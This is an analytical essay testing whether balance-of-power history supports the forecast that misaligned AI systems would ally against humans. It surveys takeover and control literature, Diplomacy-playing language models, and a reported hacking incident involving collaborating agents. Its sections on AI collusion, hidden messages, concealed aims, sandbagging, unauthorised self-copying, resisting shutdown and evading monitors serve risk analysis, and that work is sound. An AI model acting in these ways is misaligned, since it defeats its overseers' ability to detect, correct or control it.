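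Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, replied that historians and philosophers of science had largely rejected Lakatos's model. He added that disagreement among realists was a sign of variety rather than decline, and that Vasquez had overlooked relevant work. He also called the treatment of his own research "both inconsistent and demonstrably inaccurate". Walt wanted to do without Lakatos, whereas Waltz, another of Vasquez's critics, wanted Lakatos's model used more faithfully. In a 2003 passage quoted by E-International Relations, Waltz praised Lakatos for demolishing the idea that facts alone can test a theory.

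Walt's point about disagreement is stronger. Two realists who make opposite predictions can both be doing good research if each accepts that the evidence might prove him wrong. The problem arises when someone counts it as a success for realism whichever prediction turns out to be right.

Schweller (1997), in *New Realist Research on Alliances*, denied that recent work had refuted Waltz. He argued that this work had added the characteristics of individual states to Waltz's theory, which turned it into a theory of foreign policy. He wrote that history showed states both balancing and bandwagoning, and that the useful question was under what conditions they did each. This is the most helpful of the three replies, though it retreats from his 1994 claim about which behaviour was more common. Coding also remains a problem, because a researcher testing whether greedy states bandwagon more than contented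 ones still needs a rule for recognising bandwagoning and a way to measure greed.

Vasquez stood by the charge and printed a longer version of the article, with answers to his critics, in a new edition of *The Power of Power Politics* in 1999. In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999), Legro and Moravcsik agreed with much of his analysis but denied that balancing was a strong test of realism, because other kinds of theory also predict it. That seems right, and it makes the count easier to do fairly. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon similarly recommended studying balancing separately from the argument over realism. How often states balanced is a historical question that someone can answer without judging Waltz's theory.

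### What a fair count would fix in advance

Vasquez asked researchers to specify how rival explanations differ before looking at the evidence. For a count of balancing, this means choosing the threats first, by a measure that does not depend on how anyone responded. Levy and Thompson's threshold, a third of the great powers' total military strength, would work for bids to dominate Europe if the researcher measured strength before any coalition formed. Threats from neighbours would need a separate list, chosen by a rule such as a territorial demand backed by troops on the border.

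The researcher would then list every state within reach of each threat, including those that did nothing, and report great powers and small states separately. For each threat, the researcher would record each state's position once, as of a fixed date, perhaps a year after the threat began or just before an attack on that state, whichever came first. Without a fixed date, a researcher can choose the moment when Turkey or Austria best fits the argument. Later changes of side would go in a separate table.

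Behaviour and motive should also have separate columns. The behaviour column would record only whether a government allied with the strong state, allied against it, raised its military spending by more than a set amount, declared neutrality, or did several of these. The motive column would record whom the government feared and what it hoped to gain, with the evidence for each judgement. Readers could then apply Walt's definition, Schweller's or their own to the same data. A marker would identify states under direct attack or occupation, so that readers could calculate the totals with and without them.

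At least two historians should code the cases without seeing each other's answers. If they disagreed about Romania, Spain and Turkey in the ten-decision example but agreed about the rest, readers would know that the result depended on those three. The historians should also look for attack plans that governments considered and abandoned, and report how many they found, even though the count would be incomplete.

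Finally, the researcher should say beforehand which results would count against which claim, since balancing can be more common than bandwagoning and still make up a minority of responses. The researcher should also count joint balancing separately.

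## The prediction that AI systems would unite against human dominance

The prediction about AI is a prediction of joint balancing, because one AI system that resisted its developers alone would not confirm it. As a balance-of-power argument, it has three steps:

1. Misaligned AI systems with different aims would each find human control an obstacle.
2. Actors that face the same dominant threat tend to combine against it.
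3. Misaligned AI systems would therefore combine against humans.

The second step is the disputed claim about states. The argument also depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that humans are still the stronger side when the systems choose whom to join, since otherwise the alliance would not be balancing. The second is that each system expects to lose less to the other systems than to humans. If two systems each want all the world's computers for different purposes, each may have as much to fear from the other as from its developers.

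### Why an AI system might oppose human control

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue for something close to the first step. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, and expect misaligned AGIs to gain power at humanity's expense. One reason they give, citing the realist John Mearsheimer, is that many kinds of power, such as military power, are zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. They also think humans would probably try to disable or correct a misaligned system, which would give it a reason to weaken them first. This reasoning applies to each system separately, so it would hold even if the systems were enemies.

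*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes a resemblance between neo-realist theory and arguments that AI will seek power. It describes a possible security dilemma in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects humans to shut it down. Each side might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. This conflict does not depend on an alliance among AI systems.

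The prediction first requires power-seeking AI to emerge, which is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of this happening by 2043. They also quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI might offer its code to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. Such an AI would be engaging in external balancing, but by allying with some humans against others rather than uniting with other AI systems.

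### Alliances based on better bargaining

An online essay, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, explicitly predicts that AI systems would unite against humans even if their goals conflicted with one another. It responds to a proposal to control several superhuman systems by playing them off against each other. The idea was that systems misaligned with humanity are probably misaligned with one another too, so humans might be able to give each one a reason to betray the rest.

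The writer thought this would fail. Superhuman systems might reason so similarly that each could predict the others and join a shared plan without discussing it. They might learn to verify their aims by reading one another's code, then build a successor that pursued a weighted mix of those aims. Or they might hide messages in ordinary text. The writer found these possibilities plausible but unnecessary to the argument. If AI systems can negotiate much faster with each other than with humans, they will have many more chances to improve their own deals, and humans will be left out.

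Whether an AI system would join a revolt depends partly on how much it gets under human control and how far it trusts its partner. Suppose a joint revolt has a 30 per cent chance of success, and a system would get half of what it wants if the revolt succeeded and nothing if it failed. Revolt is then worth 15 per cent of what it wants. A system that gets 10 per cent under human control would join, while one that gets 20 per cent would not. If there is also an even chance that its partner will report the plan, revolt is worth only 7.5 per cent, and both would stay out. The proposal to play systems off against each other therefore relies on good rewards and mutual distrust. The essay's answer is that the systems could remove the distrust and offer each other more than any reward humans offered.

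AI systems may find it harder to remove their distrust of one another than the writer expected. Current language models are neural networks, and their aims, if they have any, are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. One AI system might be no better at working out another's aims from those numbers than a person is at working out someone's aims from a brain scan. A program that can copy itself to another computer may also be hard to punish for breaking a promise.

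Even if the essay is right, its argument is not about balancing, because the partners in its comparisons are stronger than their victims. The writer compares AI systems to oligarchs who hate each other but exploit the same population, and to rival colonial powers that cooperate against native peoples. Such cooperation is more like Prussia, Austria and Russia dividing Poland than like the coalition against Napoleon.

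A critic replying below the essay objected that colonial powers had mostly fought one another, with native peoples taking different sides. The wars between Britain and France in North America support the critic, but European governments also divided much of Africa by negotiation. The essay's writer answered that the colonised seldom benefited from playing one side against another. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects rivalry among AI systems to protect humans, but in making it the writer concedes that the rivals may not unite.

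The same critic instead expected AI systems that partly shared human aims to form a coalition around humanity. The misaligned systems might then form a counter-coalition, as Germany and Japan did out of necessity. This is closer to balance-of-power reasoning, because the misaligned systems would be responding to a common opponent. But the result would be two rival blocs with AI systems in both, rather than AI against humanity.

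### Balance-of-power reasoning with other targets

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, used similar logic to recommend an alliance that includes humans. He argued that many AI systems could cooperate to stop any one of them from seizing too much control, much as people with different interests can unite against a would-be dictator. He called such a collective of AIs and humans a Leviathan. He thought it would be useless if one system were more powerful than all the others combined, and catastrophic if the AIs colluded against humans. Still, he thought it plausible that a group of AIs with different goals would be less dangerous than a single powerful one.

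Hendrycks and the common-sense essay therefore disagree about whom AI systems would find most threatening. If the strongest actor is another AI, the second step of the argument gives weaker systems a reason to side with humans. Weaker systems would have the same reason if humans were stronger but had shown that they would tolerate some AI systems, because in Walt's theory a threat depends partly on perceived intentions.

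*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses "balance of power" in another sense. Two parties that can destroy each other, such as two nuclear-armed countries, have a reason to reach an agreement. That reason disappears if one finds a way to destroy the other with near certainty. The concern is that humans would become the weaker party and could no longer negotiate with AI. One sufficiently powerful system would be enough, so this concern does not depend on AI systems joining forces.

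*The Coalition* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts humans in the position of the states that balance. MIRI, a research group that studies risks from advanced AI, has proposed an international agreement to halt advances in AI capabilities. It compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition and gives historical examples of former rivals that allied against an urgent common threat. If threatened states often hide or leave the balancing to others, that is a problem for both this proposal and the prediction about AI systems.

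### Writers who only raise the possibility

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is more cautious. He wrote that misaligned systems would compete for power with humans and each other, and might also cooperate. He could imagine systems with fairly different objectives that "communicate and coordinate in opposition to humans", but he did not say this was likely. He thought copies of a single system might coordinate much better than human groups do. Such copies would probably share their aims, so their cooperation would be more like discipline within one army than an alliance between states.

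None of the six premises in Carlsmith's main argument requires AI systems to form an alliance. He pointed out that no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees have little power over their own future. AI systems could likewise take control from humans without uniting, even while competing with one another. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, whether or not AI systems unite, at about 5 per cent, and in 2022 he raised it to over 10 per cent.

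*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had earlier suggested that systems serving different interests might negotiate a shared set of goals, much as people do in politics and trade. It also warned that the results of competition among them would be very hard to predict. *Threat Model*, another online essay, lists coordination among AI systems that excludes humans as one of several dangers. Neither passage argues that fear of human dominance would lead AI systems to ally.

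### Language models playing Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, AI systems face a choice much like the one states face. Seven players control European powers in the years before the First World War. They negotiate, then reveal their moves at the same time, so any of them can break a promise. According to the rules published by Every, a media company that ran games between language models, the map has 34 supply centres and the first power to own 18 wins. The other six can still stop a power with 17 centres if they hold the remaining 17. Each of them has a reason to resist the leader but also a reason to leave that to the others.

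Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy at a human level. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, observed that it had learned to exploit features of the negotiation phase. Cicero was tested mainly against people, so its results show that an AI system can negotiate alliances, but not whether several AI systems would form one against humans.

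In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), general-purpose language models played all seven powers. In the main test, the evaluated model played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model. Each power could rate another from −2 (enemy) to +2 (ally). Each game's score combined how long a power survived, how many centres it held and how early it won.

| Experiment | Number of runs | Result |
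|---|---|---|
| Different models play France, with negotiation | 20 games for each model, up to the game year 1925 | Attitudes towards a player usually worsened as its forces grew, but OpenAI's o3 kept good relations despite a large army |
| o3 and Kimi-K2 play France with and without negotiation | The same benchmark for each model | o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation and by 0.65 points with it |
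| Turkey tries to win over powers that all regard it as an enemy | 20 trials for each of six methods of persuasion | Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness |
| Devstral-Small plays France with basic or very aggressive instructions | 10 games with each | France won 3 games with the basic instructions and 9 with the aggressive ones |

The worsening attitudes in the first experiment are some evidence that language models treat a growing power as a threat, but they don't show that the other players attacked it together. A player can call France an enemy and still leave the fighting to a neighbour, as many states did with Germany in the 1930s. The exception for o3 fits Walt better than Waltz, because a strong player that seemed friendly caused less alarm.

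o3's good relations may have had a cost. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3 had been reluctant to take territory from its allies, which would explain why its lead over Kimi-K2 was larger without negotiation. The larger gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), while the smaller one could easily be (p = 0.79). If they are right, diplomacy restrained the strong player without any coalition against it.

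The Turkey experiment suggests that such coalitions might not last. Six powers began with Turkey as a common enemy, yet some changed their attitude after a single phase of negotiation. Another small model, Mistral-Small, controlled all six, and it was also easy to influence with a fake administrator's command. More capable models might be harder to persuade. The experiment measured changes in declared attitudes, so a power that stopped calling Turkey an enemy might still have attacked it.

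With the aggressive instructions, France won nine games out of ten, so the other six powers usually failed to stop a would-be hegemon. As with Rome and Qin, we can't tell from that outcome whether they tried. It does show how much the results depend on a model's instructions. A researcher who counted balancing in such games might get different answers depending on whether the players were told to protect themselves or to conquer.

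In one game in Every's project, players did form a coalition against a leader. When Germany, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, seemed close to winning, o3 organised the other players to stop it. But o3 also secretly protected Germany from elimination, then turned on its partners and won. Qin had profited in a similar way from the coalition against Qi in 284 BCE. The game is evidence that language models can combine against a leader, but we can't infer how often they do from a single episode picked out because it was dramatic. In the same project, Anthropic's Claude models tended to prefer peace even when it meant losing.

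These games test the second step of the prediction better than they test the whole prediction. The models were playing states, not defending their own aims, and no human power was trying to control them. In the main benchmark, the six opponents were all copies of one model. The models had probably learned from books and articles about the balance of power, so they may have repeated what they had read. The models date from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

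A better test would mix models from several developers and count how many of the other players attacked the leader, supported an attack, stayed out or helped it in the year after one power first reached, say, 12 centres. Asking a model what a government should do in a written foreign-policy scenario would be less informative, because its advice to a state might differ from its own conduct. To test the AI prediction directly, researchers would need to let models with conflicting goals choose between reporting one another to a human overseer and working together to avoid the overseer's control, and to vary the overseer's strength. If the models cooperated just as often when the overseer was weak, fear of a dominant power would not explain their cooperation.

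### The Hugging Face incident

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of how OpenAI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

This is a striking example of cooperation among AI agents but weak evidence of balancing. All the agents came from one developer, so they probably had much more in common than the systems in the prediction, which have different aims. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's report among their evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, the score that training teaches them to seek. Agents can cooperate, break rules and harm others while pursuing a higher score without resisting human dominance.

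The incident is more informative about whether AI agents would have the opportunity to unite. Another reader of the common-sense essay replied that collusion would be very difficult if developers ran AI systems as separate services that did not retain requests after answering them. That may still be true of systems built that way, but the agents in this incident were able to collaborate.

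## What the record of states implies for AI systems

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were able to work together, but many states that were also able to do so never allied against a dominant power. Great powers often allied against one of their number that came close to dominating Europe. Small states seldom allied against such a power, and great powers mostly didn't ally against the leading sea power. The record therefore doesn't support a general rule that threatened actors ally, and a forecast about AI systems depends on which of these groups they would most resemble.

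### Three historical comparisons

| Comparison | Ability to resist | Threat to survival | Contact with possible allies | Accommodation on offer | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state beside a strong neighbour, such as Denmark in 1940 | Very low | Often | Poor, or help would come too late | Sometimes, in return for concessions | Stayed neutral or gave way |
| Second-rank great power facing a land power, such as Austria in 1805 | High as part of a coalition | Often | Good | Often, but unreliable | Joined some coalitions and stayed out of others |
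| State dealing with a distant naval power, such as the United States in its relations with Britain after 1815 | Low at sea | Rarely | Good | Usually, through trade | Tolerated the naval power or allied with it |

Today's AI systems most resemble the small state. They run on computers that people own, and a developer can shut a system down or retrain it. Like Dorland in the invented example, a single system that joined a revolt would take a large risk without changing the result. This comparison suggests compliance and few coalitions, but it fits less well if a system can run as thousands of copies. The copies might act as one, unlike the nine states of Dorland's size, which together had nearly Corland's strength but chose separately.

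The comparison with second-rank great powers would fit later AI systems that ran factories, power grids or weapons, because people could not easily do without them. Levy and Thompson found that great powers regularly balanced against land powers close to hegemony, but this doesn't show that AI systems would form a coalition against humans, whose control over AI is more complete than any state's control over Europe ever was. A leading state with a third of the great powers' strength faces rivals who together have twice as much. If humans control 95 per cent of the resources that matter in a conflict, all the AI systems together have 5 per cent and would lose even if every one of them joined.

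Joint balancing is therefore most plausible when AI systems could defeat humans together but humans are still stronger than any one of them. Before that, even joint resistance would fail. Once a single system is stronger than humanity, an alliance among several would look more like the partition of Poland, in which stronger states divided a weaker one among themselves. Nobody knows whether there would be a period when AI systems could win only together, or how long it would last.

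The naval comparison is the most reassuring. Levy and Thompson thought sea powers faced few coalitions because they wanted access to markets more than other great powers' territory. People might likewise supply AI systems with chips, electricity and repairs, and get useful work in return. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to examine how long such an exchange would keep benefiting humans. In the model, people have leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them only if the AI depends on what they supply or they can otherwise make it worse off.

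Suppose the AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without human help, and people could destroy another 10 per cent in a conflict. It would give up at most 40 per cent of all resources to keep the peace. If people need 25 per cent to be as well off as they were before AI, a deal is possible. But if the AI no longer needs human help, it will give up at most 10 per cent, and no deal it would accept leaves people as well off as before. Mohseni assumes but does not prove that both the AI's need for human help and the damage people could do shrink as AI becomes more capable.

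The comparison also fails because humans are close to the AI systems they develop. A developer can try to change a system's aims, whereas Britain could blockade a country but not change what its government wanted. For a misaligned system, retraining might be worse than conquest was for a state. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that a system that expects to be replaced by a new version might also act against humans, even if it is unsure of success. Like Greece when it received an ultimatum in 1940, it would have no time to wait.

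Of the three comparisons, the one with small states fits current AI systems best. The comparison with second-rank great powers may fit better as AI gains control of more resources. The naval comparison would apply only if people left a system's aims alone, which would be unwise if those aims were dangerous.

### What the other responses would look like

States had many alternatives to joint balancing, and most have a counterpart for AI systems.

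| Response | AI counterpart | What people would see |
|---|---|---|
| Internal balancing | Acquiring money or computers, or making unauthorised copies of itself | Perhaps unexplained use of resources |
| Hiding | Complying outwardly while keeping other aims | Good behaviour |
| Shelter-seeking | Depending on a developer or government that protects it from shutdown or retraining | Loyal service to one group of people |
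| Bandwagoning | Helping humans against other AI systems | Useful safety work |
| Transcending | Seeking legal rights or agreed rules for how people treat AI | Open negotiation |
| Buck-passing | Leaving resistance to other systems | Good behaviour |
| Hedging | Serving its developer while staying on good terms with other systems | Mostly good behaviour |

AI systems could hide more completely than states did. Switzerland announced its neutrality, and other states knew it had interests of its own. A compliant AI system might conceal that it had any aims besides those its developer intended.

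An AI could seek shelter because humans are divided. A company might resist calls to shut down a profitable system, and a government might protect one that gave it a military advantage. Mohseni's model suggests that a protector has little bargaining power if the AI can get the same help from several others. Middle Eastern governments had similar freedom to choose among protectors during the Cold War.

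A system that helped humans catch a misaligned rival would be bandwagoning, either from fear of its developer or for a reward. Its help could be valuable but would be weak evidence of good aims. Denmark went back to war against Sweden in 1709 to share in the spoils, and an AI system might likewise help in order to remove a competitor.

Transcending would require people to offer some accommodation. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses legal entities called A-corps, through which AI agents could acquire resources under legal supervision. If an A-corp turned out to be misaligned, the law could confiscate its assets and dissolve it. The obvious danger is that a system might behave well while it builds up the resources it needs to turn on people. The paper argues that legal channels make those resources visible. This is a reasonable answer as long as the state can still enforce a judgment against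 the system.

### Why a missing coalition would not show safety

If several AI systems served people for years without combining against them, that would be good news but weak evidence about the systems' aims. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is misaligned. An aligned system always complies, and a misaligned one complies 95 per cent of the time because it expects people to catch it if it doesn't. After we see the system comply, the chance that it is misaligned falls only to 19 per cent. If misaligned systems complied just half the time, the chance would fall to 11 per cent. So the better a misaligned system is at judging when resistance would fail, the less we learn from its good behaviour.

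Carlsmith expected this problem to continue after developers had released a system. The system might behave well for a long time because seeking power was not yet worth the risk, then seek it once other misaligned systems had disrupted society. He also thought that more capable systems might produce fewer early warnings, because they could better predict which attempts people would detect. States sometimes waited in this way. Austria and Prussia were allied with Napoleon in 1812 but joined the coalition against him in 1813, so a record that ended in 1812 would list both as his allies.

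It is also unsafe to infer that an AI is misaligned because it hides its capabilities. In another part of Mohseni's model, people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If highly capable systems are not too common and hiding has little downside, all of them hide what they can do, including the aligned ones, because they all value continuing to operate. In that case, evidence that a system underperformed on purpose would not show whether it was misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt an AI on its capability alone.

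### When choices depend on one another

Even if we knew how often threatened states resisted, we could not calculate the chance of an AI coalition without knowing how closely the systems' choices are correlated. Suppose five systems each have a 0.3 chance of joining a revolt, which needs at least three of them to succeed. They might choose independently, or they might all make the same choice. In an intermediate case, there is an even chance of either, which gives any two systems' choices a correlation of 0.5.

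| Result | Independent choices | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None joins | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| One or two join | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| At least three join | 16% | 23% | 30% |
| All five join | 0.2% | 15% | 30% |

On average 1.5 systems join in every column, but correlation makes it much more likely that all five do. It also removes the small, failed revolts that might have warned people. But correlation can also hurt a revolt's chances. If each system had a 0.7 chance of joining, at least three would join 84 per cent of the time if they chose independently, and 70 per cent of the time if their choices were perfectly correlated.

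Copies of one model may behave in almost perfect correlation, because they have the same internal settings and will often respond alike to the same information. Models from different developers can also resemble one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests that this was because the models shared much of their training text and a basic design, and their developers used similar methods to make them helpful. Some answers may also have leaked into the training data. However, forecasting is very different from deciding whether to resist human control.

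Models can also agree simply because they get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that two such models will agree more often than chance predicts. How much of their agreement looks excessive depends on the researcher's baseline. Shared circumstances also made states act alike. Romania, Bulgaria and Finland all broke with Germany within about a month in 1944 because the Soviet army was advancing on all three. AI systems might likewise all comply because they face the same strong overseer, and all stop complying when it weakens.

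Copies of the same model do not always produce the same results. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites research in which changing the order in which agents interacted substantially altered their collective decisions, even with the same models and instructions. Perfect correlation between copies is therefore an extreme case, and the actual correlation probably depends on how much their situations differ.

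Whether AI instances act alike may also affect whether they stay aligned. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a lineage, or family of related AI instances, in which alignment is a disadvantage in normal times but an advantage during shocks. If the instances choose separately, the lineage can include both aligned and self-directed members, which protects it whether or not a shock occurs. If they must all act alike, the lineage loses that protection and alignment becomes harder to sustain.

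The governments in the historical record had different rulers, locations and ambitions. Austria and Russia still fought in 1805 when Prussia stayed out of the coalition. If 30 per cent of threatened states resisted, that figure would summarise many partly separate decisions. Five copies of one model might in effect make a single decision, so we could not tell from the historical share which column of the table applied to them.

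### Better coordination and stronger control

The best argument for expecting more cooperation from AI systems than from states is that AI systems may escape the collective-action problem. In the earlier example, all five states stayed out of a war, though each would have been better off if all had joined. Five copies of an AI system that were certain to choose alike would either all join and gain, or all stay out and gain nothing. They would join if each treated its own choice as settling what the others did, which is a disputed way to reason.

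*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives further reasons why AI systems might cooperate. Very capable systems might communicate quickly, use tools that reveal one another's inner workings, or reason better about joint decisions. The paper treats cooperation as particularly likely between copies of a system, or between a system and its improved versions, because they may share the same goals.

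Experiments offer some evidence that different models can coordinate. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models often agreed with one another even when their partner was a different model instead of a copy. But pairs that gave similar answers without any incentive also tended to give similar answers when researchers rewarded different ones. Some of the agreement was therefore habit, which could hurt systems that needed to divide up tasks. Choosing matching answers is also much easier than carrying out a secret plan against an overseer.

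However, humans have powers over AI systems that no hegemon had over other states. Louis XIV could bribe a prince to leave a coalition, but he could not inspect the prince's thoughts or change his ambitions. Developers can test a system, reward it for reporting a plot, retrain it or replace it. Carlsmith thought serious failures might also lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and that such corrections could well be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

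These powers work only if people can detect the problem. Carlsmith warns that punishing a system for lying might teach it to avoid only the lies that people would discover. Rewards also depend on trust. Mohseni applies the commitment problem to AI, arguing that a system that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so people may prefer to halt it while they can.

Mohseni also calculates how strong the penalties would have to be if AI variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Misaligned variants spread if punishment takes, on average, a smaller share of their resources than aligned variants leave to humans. Suppose aligned variants leave 20 per cent to humans and a misaligned variant loses 80 per cent of its resources if caught. Monitors must then catch at least a quarter of the misaligned variants to keep them from spreading.

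If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, some of them may be misaligned too. Suppose the monitors would catch half of the misaligned variants if every monitor were aligned, and that the detection rate falls in proportion to the misaligned share of the population. Misaligned variants then die out if they start below half of the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population. The result is a problem for any plan to control AI systems mainly by having them report one another.

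Human control matters more than better coordination for today's systems, because developers still own the computers and can change the models. The argument from better coordination would be stronger if systems became harder to inspect and people depended on them more.

### How far to move a forecast

If a forecast of joint balancing by AI systems rests on the belief that threatened actors usually combine, the record of states should lower it. The reduction should be largest for separately developed systems that are still weak compared with humans, since they most resemble the small states that rarely balanced. The record doesn't establish the exact size of the reduction, but halving the odds seems about the most that such a loose comparison can justify. That would turn a forecast of 50 per cent into 33 per cent, or one of 10 per cent into about 5 per cent.

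The record should do little to change a forecast that separate AI systems will combine when together they could seriously threaten human control, because second-rank great powers often did combine, though late and with important members missing. It should hardly change a forecast that copies of one model will unite because they have the same aims. It should not change estimates of how likely AI systems are to be misaligned, or of whether one system could take control alone.
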